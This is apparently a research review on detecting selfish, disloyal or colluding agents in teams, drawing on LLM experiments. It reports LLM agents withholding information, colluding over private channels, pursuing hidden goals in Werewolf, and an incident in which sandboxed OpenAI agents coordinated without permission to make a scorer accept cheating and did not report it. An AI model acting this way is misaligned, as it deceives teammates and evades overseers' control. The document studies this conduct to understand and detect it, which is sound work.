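The method also depends on how much the agents can see. Agents that learned only from the punishments they witnessed did better than ordinary learners but not as well as those with access to every punishment. The classifiers also had to stop learning after an early phase. Otherwise, total rewards rose quickly and then fell, possibly because the agents forgot which behaviour to punish once it had become rare.

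One advantage of this approach is that agents with different owners can keep their rewards and decision rules private. But an owner could remove its agent's internal bonus and leave the punishing to everyone else's agents, so the second-order problem passes from the agents to their owners.

### Rewards and punishments among language models

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a language model played a game of 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. It then contributed up to 20 tokens to its group's pot, which grew by 60 per cent before the members shared it equally.

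In the group with sanctions, agents could spend up to 20 more tokens to reward or punish others. Each token spent on a reward gave another agent 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took away 3. Each agent earned 52 per round if everyone cooperated fully and no one punished, and 40 if everyone free-rode. The prompts explained the rules but gave the agents no goal.

| | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Average payoff |
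|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

In the human experiment on which this one was based, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average and punished 1.66 times for every reward. All the language models rewarded more often than they punished. The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, generally contributed less than the others. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the result for o3-mini comes from a single run. Reasoning may not fully explain the lower contributions, since the newer, self-interested models that Tewolde and colleagues tested defected in single-round games even without reasoning.

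Each token spent on punishment leaves the group 4 tokens poorer, whereas a reward only moves a token from one agent to another. With contributions of 18.7 tokens, the Llama agents would have earned about 51 each if they had never punished. They earned 46.8, less than the GPT-4o agents, which contributed 5 fewer tokens but did not punish. The o3-mini agents earned less than they would have if nobody had contributed or punished.

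*Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) compares reward and punishment in general terms. A reward adds to the group's welfare if the recipient gains more than the giver pays. Punishment always reduces group welfare directly, but can still benefit the group by changing behaviour. In the language-model game, a full contribution adds 12 tokens to the group's total, so spending up to 3 tokens on punishment is worthwhile if it brings about one extra full contribution. Members spend nothing on a threat that works, but may have to keep paying rewards as long as they want cooperation.

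The table does not show that rewards made the successful models cooperate, because those models may have been more inclined both to contribute and to reward. A fair test would give the same model only rewards in some games and only punishments in others.

Punishment did not help in a more recent test with small models. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, gave six sizes of Qwen 2.5 the game and punishments that Herrmann and colleagues had used. With punishment available, final-round contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens, whereas they rose by about 12 in the human experiments.

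In three of the six Qwen 2.5 model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment. The largest model mostly punished low contributors. Revenge does not explain the pattern, because being punished in one round barely changed how likely an agent was to punish in the next. Calling the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" made no consistent difference. When Teo's program could not read an answer, it counted it as no punishment, so the models may have punished more than it recorded. Qwen 2.5 is an old model family, and stronger models may choose their targets better.

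Language models also seem to avoid making team members punish each other. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed and wrote rules for themselves in 30 runs across three environments. They often proposed penalties, but never a rule under which one agent would accept a loss to punish another. They always left it to an overseer or the simulation software to impose the penalty. A team with neither could adopt such penalties but would have nobody to impose them.

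## Can a team verify collaboration when preferences are hidden?

*Tasks for agent-based negotiation teams* raises a further objection to social norms. Even with a central authority to impose penalties, a team may be unable to tell whether its members are collaborating, because it does not know their preferences. The survey's example is a member who should look for better deals for the team but already does well out of the current one.

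Suppose four friends each have a software agent, and the agents are booking a joint holiday. Three of them bargain with one travel agency while the fourth looks for other agencies. The first agency has offered a hotel by the sea, which is exactly what the fourth agent's owner wants. This owner would gain nothing from a deal the other friends would prefer, so the agent has a reason to stop looking and report that it found nothing better.

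The other agents can't see how hard the fourth agent searched, so this is partly a problem of hidden action. But in Holmström's model everybody knows what the members want, while here the team doesn't know which members have a reason to slack. If the fourth agent's owner hated the sea, the agent would search hard for its owner's sake, and the others couldn't tell that case from this one.

### What a failed search proves

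An agent's search for a better deal can fail for several reasons. There may be no better deal, or the agent may be bad at searching. It may have looked for a lower price when the others wanted a shorter flight, or it may have hardly looked because it preferred the current deal.

Repeated failures provide some evidence of shirking. Suppose one member in ten shirks, a loyal searcher finds nothing 60 per cent of the time, and a shirker finds nothing 90 per cent of the time. Out of 100 members, 54 of the 90 loyal ones and 9 of the 10 shirkers will fail on their first search, so a member who fails once has a 9/63, or about 14 per cent, chance of being a shirker. Each further independent failure multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so after five failures the chance is about 46 per cent. It takes eleven failures to pass 90 per cent, and a single success offsets more than three of them.

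Even this is optimistic, because the failures may not be independent. If all five searches cover the same agencies and none of them has a better deal, the last four failures add no evidence and the chance stays at 14 per cent. Differences in skill also make shirking harder to detect. Suppose that another one in ten members is loyal but fails as often as a shirker. The chance that a member is shirking is then only about 33 per cent after five failures, and it cannot exceed 50 per cent however often the member fails.

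Knowing the member's preferences would help the team considerably. If the team knew that the member liked the present deal, and that half of such members shirk, the five failures in the original example would raise the chance that the member is shirking to about 88 per cent.

### Penalties based on weak evidence

The table shows what would happen on average to the 100 members in the original example if the team penalised anyone who failed in each of their first one, five or ten searches.

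| Failures that trigger a penalty | Loyal members penalised | Shirkers who escape |
|---|---|---|
| One | 54 | 1 |
| Five in a row | 7 | 4 |
| Ten in a row | 0.5 | 6.5 |

A strict norm mostly hits loyal members, while a lax one misses most of the shirkers.

Penalties also have to be large when the evidence is weak. Suppose a member saves 3 by not searching, and shirking raises its chance of failure by only 30 percentage points. The penalty for a failed search must then be at least 10 to deter shirking. A loyal member would pay an average of 6 per search. A bonus of 10 for each success would create the same incentive without penalising anyone, but the team would have to fund it. To set either amount correctly, the team would also need to know what the member gains by shirking, which depends on the member's hidden preferences.

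People punish readily on poor evidence. In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010) had 192 people, mostly students, play ten rounds of the four-person public-goods game. In most groups, players could punish one another, and each token spent on punishment took 3 from its target. Players saw reports of one another's contributions, which were accurate always, 90 per cent of the time or half the time, depending on the group. An inaccurate report showed a random number.

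Players punished at 13 per cent of opportunities when reports were accurate and at 25 per cent when half were wrong, although the punishments were slightly milder in the second case. The researchers had expected less punishment when reports were less reliable. With half the reports wrong, players who could punish earned 31.2 tokens per round, while those who could not punish contributed less, but their contributions imply earnings of about 35.3 tokens.

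More severe punishment can partly make up for unreliable information. In *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, Ambrus and Greiner (2011) had groups of three play for 50 rounds. In each round, every player contributed either all 20 tokens or none. In half the versions, the public record showed one contribution in ten as a failure to contribute. The table gives average earnings per round.

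| | Accurate record | Record with errors |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 22.8 | 22.0 |
| Each token spent takes away 3 | 23.7 | 19.1 |
| Each token spent takes away 6 | 25.5 | 23.5 |

When the record contained errors, groups with the milder punishment earned the least, although they earned significantly less than groups without punishment in only some of the tests. Groups with the severe punishment earned about as much as groups without punishment.

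False accusations also make up a larger share of accusations when members behave well. With errors and severe punishment, players contributed 80 per cent of the time, so about 29 per cent of the recorded failures to contribute were false. With the milder punishment, they contributed 48 per cent of the time, and about 8 per cent were false. Players who were punished after contributing were less likely to contribute in the next round.

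Voting on punishments may help. In *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, Ambrus and Greiner (2019) found that groups cooperated more and earned more when they voted on punishments, whether or not the record contained errors. This seems to be mainly because voting reduced antisocial punishment.

### Asking members what they want

If the team asks its members about their preferences, a member that knows how the team will use the answers may gain by exaggerating. Suppose that three friends want to spend 100, 120 and 200 a night on a hotel, and that the team averages the amounts their agents report. Honest reports give an average of 140, but the third agent can raise it to exactly 200 by reporting 380.

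A rule is strategy-proof if no member can gain by misreporting its preferences, whatever the others report. In this example, taking the middle report instead of the average is strategy-proof. The result is 120, and the third agent can't raise it by claiming to want a more expensive hotel.

The middle report works because prices lie on a line and each friend prefers a price closer to their own ideal. Cities have no such order. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if at least three options can win, members may rank them in any way, and no payments are allowed, the only strategy-proof rule is to let one member decide. *Tasks for agent-based negotiation teams* points out that most methods for merging members' beliefs are also open to manipulation.

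Payments make honest reporting possible in many more cases. The best-known scheme, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, chooses the option with the highest total reported value, then charges each member for the loss its participation causes the others.

For example, Ann, Ben and Cara must choose between a hotel by the sea and one in the city. The sea is worth 50 more than the city to Ann, but 20 less to Ben and 20 less to Cara, so the total favours the sea by 10. Without Ann, the other two would have chosen the city and been 40 better off between them. Ann therefore pays 40 and gains 10. She can't reduce the payment by changing her report, because it depends only on what the others report. If the sea were worth only 30 more to her, claiming 50 would get her the sea hotel but leave her 10 worse off.

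Ann's payment of 40 has to leave the team, as money does in Holmström's solution to hidden effort. If Ben and Cara shared it, each could gain by exaggerating their dislike of the sea. But when the money leaves, the three friends gain 10 from the better choice and lose 40 in payments, so they would have been better off going to the city without holding the vote.

Members can also cheat together. If Ben and Cara both claim that the sea is worth 100 less to them, the city wins and neither pays anything, because either claim alone would have been enough. The scheme also needs a common currency and somebody to collect the payments. An honest answer from the fourth agent would not make it search harder, though the team would then know to give the job to somebody else.

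### Reaching agreement without revealing everything

A negotiation team can often manage with less information. Sanchez-Anguix, Julian and colleagues (2016), in *Reaching Unanimous Agreements within Agent-Based Negotiation Teams*, designed a protocol for cases such as a team of buyers facing a seller. Each member has a private target for how good the deal must be, which it lowers as the deadline approaches. A trusted mediator runs each round:

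1. The members vote privately on the seller's latest offer, and the team accepts it only if all of them agree.
2. Otherwise, the mediator builds a counter-offer one issue at a time. It asks each member what value it needs on that issue to get as close as possible to its target.
3. The mediator adopts the most demanding answer, such as the lowest price. Members who have reached their targets drop out of the round.
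4. Once everyone has reached their target, the mediator sets any remaining issues to suit the seller.

In one example, three buyers negotiate over quality, payment date and price, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The mediator first asks for the best quality and the latest payment date, which is enough for one buyer. The other two need prices of about 0.72 and 0.55, so the mediator asks for 0.55. The seller offers 0.70. Two buyers would accept this but the third refuses, so the team rejects it. No buyer has had to disclose how it weighs price against quality.

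This works because the members' preferences are compatible and predictable. Every buyer prefers a lower price, and everyone knows this, so adopting the most demanding answer never harms a teammate. If members answer truthfully, every counter-offer meets all their current targets. In tests with long deadlines, the worst-off member of a team of four received about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.1 when one member decided for everyone. Agreement may be harder for large teams, since *Studying the impact of negotiation environments on negotiation teams' performance* (2016) reports that this protocol and three alternatives all performed worse as teams grew.

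The protocol also allows a hostile member to pass as a demanding one. A seller gains nothing by planting an agent in the team, because the mediator ignores weak demands. But a rival buyer who wants the same goods can plant an agent to prevent a deal. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues tested a saboteur that conceded like the other members but never accepted less than 0.8. They chose this behaviour because a member that never conceded would be easy to spot. The table gives the members' average result with long deadlines.

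| Votes needed to accept the seller's offer | No saboteur | One saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| 75 per cent | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 50 per cent | 0.58 | 0.53 |

Relaxing unanimity limits the damage a disloyal member can do, but it also lets the team outvote a loyal member who really does need a very good deal. Both members could cast the same votes and make the same demands.

In a milder test, members asked for 25 to 75 per cent more than they needed. Average results barely changed, but failed negotiations rose from 206 out of 4,800 to 324 when all four members exaggerated most strongly. The researchers concluded that members may have little incentive to exaggerate. However, they averaged the results over all four members, which could hide a small gain to one.

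A team can't adopt the most demanding answer when one member wants a room facing the sea and another wants one facing the garden. *Unanimously Acceptable Agreements for Negotiation Teams in Unpredictable Domains* (Sanchez-Anguix, Aydogan and colleagues, 2016) extended the protocol to such choices. Its hotel example has five such issues, including meals and room type, with 4,200 possible combinations.

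First, each member privately tells the mediator which combinations it could never accept, even at the best price. The mediator publishes a merged list of these vetoes. In each round, members propose combinations that are not on the list and rank one another's proposals. The mediator turns the rankings into points, and the combination with the most points wins. The members then settle the price and the cancellation fee using the earlier method.

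Any deal the team reaches is acceptable to every member, even if some have exaggerated. But false vetoes leave fewer combinations to choose from and may prevent a deal. The mediator cannot tell a false veto from a real one.

### Inferring motives from conduct

A team can also try to learn its members' preferences from what they do. In the hotel tests, some agents estimated which combinations their teammates would accept. They counted how often each feature, such as a sea view, appeared in combinations that had won a vote and in those that members had vetoed or rejected. They combined the counts using Bayes' theorem, treating the features as independent.

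Learning usually helped when the members had different preferences. In teams with very different preferences facing one tough opponent, the product of the four members' results was 0.209 with learning and 0.174 without it. Learning made no significant difference when members had similar preferences.

The agents used the same method on their opponents and sometimes misread them. Near the end of the negotiation, one opponent had still proposed only about five different combinations, so the agents had little to learn from. Another insisted on its favourite features until shortly before the deadline, so the agents underestimated how much it liked other features. A teammate could mislead them in similar ways. Because the method counts vetoes as evidence, a member's false vetoes also distort its teammates' estimate of what the team wants.

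A team can infer a member's goals from its behaviour only if it assumes something about the member's ability. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its behaviour, usually assumes that the agent pursues those goals fairly competently. When a member's searches keep failing, the team doubts that assumption. Even if an agent is perfectly competent, several goals can explain the same behaviour.

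Comparing a member's conduct in different situations can help separate skill from motive. Suppose a member finds better deals 40 per cent of the time when its owner dislikes the present offer, but only 10 per cent of the time when its owner likes it. Lack of skill alone would not explain the difference. But the team can't make this comparison without knowing which offers the owner likes, and the owner may keep that private. A member that expects the comparison could also search badly on purpose in both situations, at some loss to its owner.

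### Communication and trust

People in teams often cooperate more when they can talk about what they intend to do. *How communication increases interpersonal cooperation in mixed-motive situations* reports two experiments. In the first, which used a three-choice prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated more after talking about the task but not after talking about something else. In the second, both sending a message about the task and receiving a cooperative one increased cooperation. The proposed explanation is that such messages activate norms of fairness and trust. Pavitt (2018), in *The Path to Cooperative Action during Group Social Dilemmas*, likewise links the effect of communication to trust, group identity and norms of reciprocity.

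Communication may therefore work largely by changing what people do, without giving their partners proof of what they want. It is less clear whether this holds for AI agents. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes communication as almost entirely untested in strategic interaction between people and AI. Since the language models in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* often broke their promises, a team should not treat an agent's stated intentions as strong evidence.

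*Team cooperation dynamics in mixed-motive teams* describes research on teams of people and AI agents in an online game, where selfish actions earned a player more but drained the team's shared resources. Messages reduced players' uncertainty about a teammate's motives or skills, and teams whose members had similar motives from the start cooperated steadily. In teams whose members' motives stayed in conflict, players eventually gave even cooperative teammates low trust ratings.

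## Can tests tell an unwilling AI agent from an incapable one?

In the holiday example, the fourth agent's failed search could mean that it was disloyal or bad at searching, and its teammates had no way to find out. Researchers who test language models have a better chance of finding out, because they choose the agents' goals and can change one part of a task without changing the rest. In the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game, for instance, researchers used a scripted partner and questions about payoffs to learn which models understood an incentive and which would help at a private loss. Other experiments from 2026 used larger teams or longer tasks, where an agent can fail in many more ways.

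### Automating one side of an exchange

The agents in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* lost nothing by helping each other. Ten copies of the same model worked for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. Together they held 100 pieces of information, and each agent always had two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. A public directory showed who held what. On its turn, an agent could request information, send it and submit finished tasks as often as it liked. Sending carried no penalty, and the sender kept its own copy.

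Each agent earned $10,000 for every task it submitted and nothing for helping others, but the prompt told all agents to cooperate and maximise the system's total revenue. A purely selfish agent would have been indifferent to requests for help, while one that followed its instructions would have answered them all. The researchers set the ceiling at 204 tasks per run, the number completed by a simple program that requested everything it needed, answered every request and promptly submitted every task.

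A team can fall short of the ceiling because its members do not ask for information, do not share it or do not submit their work. To separate these causes, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software sent every necessary request, so poor results suggested that the agents were unwilling to share. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, so poor results suggested that the agents were bad at asking for information or submitting their work. The table gives completed tasks as a percentage of the ceiling.

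| | No automation | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |

Gemini-2.5-Flash shared information well but was bad at asking for it, so it did well only when software made the requests. OpenAI's o3 had the opposite problem. Its agents completed nearly all their tasks when software supplied the information, but very few when they depended on one another. General ability did not predict the results. Although o3 is stronger than o3-mini, its teams completed a third as many tasks.

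The private notes that agents wrote each round support this diagnosis for o3. A keyword search found language about withholding, bargaining or putting the agent's own tasks first in 39 per cent of o3's notes, and in none of the notes by Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although there were no rules about trading.

The diagnosis is doubtful for o3-mini. The researchers classify its failure as a failure to cooperate, but only 0.1 per cent of its notes contained such language, and without automation it answered 95 per cent of requests. Unwillingness also does not explain why automatic requests cut its output by two-thirds, since an agent that refuses to share should do no worse when others ask more often. Messages per completed task rose from about 4 to 23, so the requests may have overwhelmed the agents.

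The version with automatic requests also measured more than willingness, because agents still had to submit their own tasks. In that version, o3-mini submitted only 61 per cent of the tasks for which it had all the information, and o3 43 per cent. If o3 had submitted all of these tasks and nothing else had changed, it would have reached about 36 per cent of the ceiling. Withholding or delay therefore probably explains much, but not all, of o3's shortfall.

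### Remedies as a second test

The researchers then tried three remedies, which also help to test the diagnosis. One was a bonus of $1,000, a tenth of the value of a task, for each piece of information an agent sent. If a small payment makes an agent share, the agent was able to share all along. The bonus raised the o3 teams' output from 34 tasks to 100, but made little difference to Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which already shared readily.

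The second remedy was an explicit protocol that told agents to request everything they needed, send what others requested, and submit as soon as they could. This should mainly help agents that are willing to cooperate but do so badly. Yet it helped two models that had seemed unwilling in the automated versions. It raised GPT-5-mini's output from 79 tasks to 157, a larger gain than the bonus produced, and o3's by 83 per cent.

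A remedy's success therefore doesn't show whether the agents were unwilling or incapable. The protocol included a direct instruction to share along with guidance on how to work, and the bonus may have reminded agents that sharing mattered as well as giving them a reason to do it.

The third remedy hid the other agents' revenues, in case agents were treating the task as a contest. Output rose by 29 per cent for o3-mini, more than with either of the other remedies. It fell by 15 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, although the margins of error overlap. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been using the public information to coordinate. This remedy also removed public system messages and the agent's own earlier notes, so it is unclear which change affected output.

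Team size can also affect whether an agent appears unwilling or incapable. DeepSeek-R1 completed about 84 tasks with ten agents and 82 with twenty, although the maximum possible number had doubled. An agent that seems competent in a small team may fail in a larger one without becoming any less willing. All eight models in the study date from 2025 and have newer successors, so the study's method is now more useful than its ranking of the models.

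### A selfish player in Werewolf

The agents in that experiment had no private goals. In *Even More Deception*, Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026) gave one agent a private goal. The agents played Werewolf, a party game in which six players on the village's side try to identify two werewolves hidden among them. Each night, the werewolves choose a player to eliminate. The village has a seer, who learns one player's role each night, and a doctor, who can protect one player. By day, the players talk and then vote in secret on whom to exile. The village wins if both werewolves are gone.

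Normally, all players want their own side to win. In the selfish version, one player wanted only to survive until the end, and in the hostile version, one player wanted its own side to lose. The researchers ran 30 games for each combination of role, goal and model.

The village won about 71 per cent of ordinary games. A single selfish player on its side lowered this by an average of 13.75 percentage points across twelve comparisons, one for each combination of three roles and four models. Only one of the twelve, the doctor played by Qwen 3.5, was statistically significant, and it would not remain so after a standard correction for testing twelve at once. The average is better evidence because nearly all the comparisons went in the same direction, but they were not independent, since they shared many of the same ordinary games. With a hostile player, all twelve were significant, and in one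 case a hostile seer lowered the village's win rate by 57 points.

Doctors did the most damage of all the selfish players. With Llama 3.3, the village won 67 per cent of games with an ordinary doctor, 40 per cent with a selfish one and 30 per cent with a hostile one. The table shows how often doctors used their protection on themselves.

| | Ordinary goal | Selfish goal | Hostile goal |
|---|---|---|---|
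| Qwen 3.5 27B | 6% | 38% | 17% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15% | 70% | 60% |
| GPT-5 mini | 9% | 24% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14% | 33% | 21% |

An observer could not identify a selfish doctor from self-protection alone, because loyal doctors also protect themselves at times. How often they do so varies between models, so the observer would need to know the rate for a loyal doctor running on the same model. Selfish players on the village's side did not survive significantly more often than ordinary ones.

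### What players thought, said and did

Fauchard and colleagues next compared the players' private reasoning with their public statements. They converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then used a program to sort the texts into three groups. For the private reasoning, the groups largely matched the three goals, except that selfish and ordinary werewolves were hard to separate. Public statements made under different goals overlapped heavily.

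The result for private reasoning is less impressive than it sounds, because players sometimes restated their goal there. One selfish villager began by writing that its sole objective was survival, so anyone reading its reasoning could have identified its goal without a sorting program.

Public talk did contain some information. On average, loyal seers revealed their role in 36 per cent of their statements, compared with 20 per cent for selfish seers. Someone who had studied many games might notice the difference, but a teammate in a single game would struggle to, because a loyal seer also has good reason to hide from the werewolves.

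Actions revealed more, since hostile players voted very differently from loyal ones, but the game kept votes and the doctor's choices secret. Other players' votes against the disloyal player hardly changed, which suggests that those players had not noticed anything.

Twice a day, the researchers also asked each player to state whether anybody was pursuing a goal outside their role. In every setting, the loyal players answered "no" over 90 per cent of the time. Players who nearly always give that answer will rarely accuse a loyal teammate, but they will also miss most disloyal ones. The loyal players failed to spot disloyalty even though Werewolf gives everyone a reason to be suspicious, perhaps because they were looking for werewolves and not for disloyal members of their own side.

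### Private goals in a shared household

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulated house on joint tasks such as moving a picture frame to the right cabinet. Most teams had two or three members. Each agent knew things the others did not, could not enter certain rooms and could send only a few messages. Half of the 300 tasks were purely cooperative, and in the other half agents also had private goals.

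The researchers first checked that agents could complete each task when they all had full information, to rule out one kind of incapacity. Later failures were therefore more likely to come from poor coordination than from trouble finding a room or picking up an object.

Private goals had no consistent effect on success at the shared task. On the easier set, Gemini Pro succeeded in 53 per cent of attempts at cooperative tasks and 22 per cent of attempts at tasks with private goals. For the other six models, the difference was less than nine percentage points. On the harder set, four of the seven models did slightly better when there were private goals, but all seven succeeded in less than 10 per cent of attempts at either kind of task.

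These comparisons are weak, because the two kinds of task differed in more than the private goals. The published percentages also correspond to only 22 cooperative and 18 mixed tasks in each set, with three attempts at each. Three of the models had some attempts that never ran but still counted as failures. A better test would use the same tasks with and without private goals.

Individual cases are more informative. In some of Juneja and colleagues' examples, private goals directly oppose the shared one, although they describe the goals as not doing so. In one example, the team had to leave a fridge open, but one member privately needed it closed. That member told the others it would close the fridge, then did. In another, two agents announced in their first messages that their private goals conflicted with the team's.

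The researchers treat such early disclosure as a failure of reasoning because it lets teammates block the private goal. But it is the best thing a member with a conflicting goal can do for the team. The others no longer have to infer its motive from its behavior, and they can renegotiate or give the job to someone else.

Other failures looked like disloyalty but probably were not. In one cooperative task, an agent knew which cabinet the picture frame belonged on but spent 15 turns on other work before telling anyone. By then, a teammate had guessed wrongly and had the frame placed on a different cabinet. To its team, the agent would have appeared to be withholding a crucial fact, yet it had no private goal to serve. The researchers manually reviewed 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor coordination of this general kind, including seven in which an agent shared a crucial fact too late.

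The agents' answers to questions about their teammates did not predict whether they could work together. On the harder set, the models correctly answered 45 per cent of questions about what other agents knew but completed only about 5 per cent of the tasks. An agent can therefore know what a teammate needs and still fail to provide it, even when it has no reason to refuse.

### A subgroup with its own objective

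Two or more members may also work together against the rest of the team. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures this in tasks where the best joint result is known or can be computed. The agents allocated software work, scheduled meetings, or moved patients and supplies between hospital departments. Each agent made its own choices, and a formula set the reward for every combination.

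The formula lets researchers calculate an agent's regret, which is how much more it could have earned if it alone had changed its choice. If two members of a team of six have an average regret of 2 and the other four have an average of 5, the pair's advantage is the difference, 3. The researchers also measured how far the team fell short of the best joint result, and had a language model rate the messages on a scale from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

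An advantage can arise by luck, so in their main experiment Nakamura and colleagues ran the same problems with and without a private channel between two randomly chosen agents. They did not suggest that the agents use the channel against anyone. They tested each of 19 models on ten problems.

With the private channel, the average rating for collusion in what agents wrote rose by 0.51 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The pair's advantage, which reflects what they achieved, rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may have had no effect on it. The advantage increased in 11 of the 19 models, about as many as one would expect by chance.

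Even the change in messages may not indicate disloyalty. In one example that the researchers present as collusion, an agent tells its partner which task it will take, suggests one for the partner and proposes that they avoid duplicates, which most teams would welcome. The experiment gave the pair both more privacy and more opportunity to communicate, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not separate the two effects. The rating model agreed with human judgements about as well as an individual human rater did, but people agreed only moderately with one another on the more detailed questions about manipulation.

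GPT-4.1-mini did show a significant gain in advantage when the researchers raised the number of problems to 50. But they had picked that model because its first result was high, and they describe the finding as exploratory.

When the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint reward, the advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models. But a colluding pair running on Kimi-K2 gained little, even when it could choose first and better options were available. A disloyal agent may therefore look cooperative because it lacks the skill to act on its goal, and a more capable version with the same goal could do more harm.

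The hospital task shows why the team's total result is not enough to detect a subgroup. One agent controlled the shared supplies. Subgroups that included it could usually gain an advantage while the team's overall shortfall stayed between 0.04 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as for loyal teams. The shortfall rose to between 0.16 and 0.30 only when such a subgroup tried to harm the team even though this also hurt the subgroup. Nakamura and colleagues recommend closer monitoring of agents with this much control over others. In separate tests, auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records both reduced collusion significantly.

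### What a working team could use

All four experiments relied on information or control that many working teams lack.

| | What the researchers knew or controlled | Would a working team have it? |
|---|---|---|
| *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* | The payoffs, a log of requests and replies, and the ability to automate either side | A shared platform could keep the log and run trials, but owners may hide what they stand to gain |
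| Fauchard and colleagues | Each player's goal, private reasoning and secret actions | It could record many actions, but would need the owners' consent to read the reasoning |
| Juneja and colleagues | The private goals, what each agent knew, and proof that the task was possible | Rarely, except in a planned exercise |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Each agent's reward, the best joint result and who was in the subgroup | Only if it can score the task, and it would have to guess who was in the subgroup |

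A team could still borrow some of these methods. In the holiday example, the team could occasionally give the fourth agent a search for which the team already knows of a better deal. A program could even deliver the offers, so that the agent only had to report them. If the agent then reported finding nothing better, the team could rule out poor searching, but the agent might have misunderstood what the others wanted.

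Such checks work only if an agent behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test. Nakamura and colleagues tried to make their tasks realistic for this reason, but they did not measure whether the models recognised that they were in an experiment.

Another possible test is to question agents in private. Ghaffarizadeh and Izadkhah (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, had ten models take part in debates and also give off-the-record answers that the other participant could not see. In settings that gave an agent social reasons to agree, its public and private decisions differed about 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent otherwise. The prompts gave the models no hidden objective, so a gap between public and private answers does not prove that an agent has one. An agent with a goal to hide may also lie in private.

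Records of reasoning can help to establish motive after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were being tested in separate sandboxes when some began to coordinate without permission. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents worked together for days to make a scoring system accept cheating. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agents often recognised that their conduct had nothing to do with their assignment, so misunderstanding cannot fully explain it. Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. These agents were not a working team with a shared plan, but the case is a reason not to rely on team members to report one another.

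Teammates notice misconduct more easily when they can see what others do. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, four agents running on GPT-5.4 mini made soup in a simulated kitchen, and in most episodes one had hidden instructions to disrupt the work. Depending on the version, it broke its promises, took over other members' jobs or left ingredients in inconvenient places. For each kind of disruption, a loyal member corrected the disruptive agent in at least 88 per cent of episodes. The loyal agents did far better than those in Werewolf, but a correction does not show that anyone had recognised a hidden goal, because a clumsy cook might have received the same message.

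Naming the culprit was also not enough to repair the damage. Teams recovered best from broken promises, where members combined a correction with a description of the problem in 61 per cent of episodes. When ingredients were misplaced, members did so in only 31 per cent of episodes, and teams did not reliably recover. More suspicion hurt teams with no culprit, which produced 37.5 per cent less when the researchers told agents to identify who was causing each problem.

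In nearly half of the corrections after broken promises, a teammate announced that it would do the job itself rather than try to change the culprit's behaviour. This works whether the other member is unwilling or incapable, as long as somebody has time to spare. *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for a similar skill. An agent must complete a task even though its colleagues may answer the wrong question, leave out details or fail to reply. It has to check what it receives and keep track of what is still missing, which it can do without knowing why a colleague let it down.
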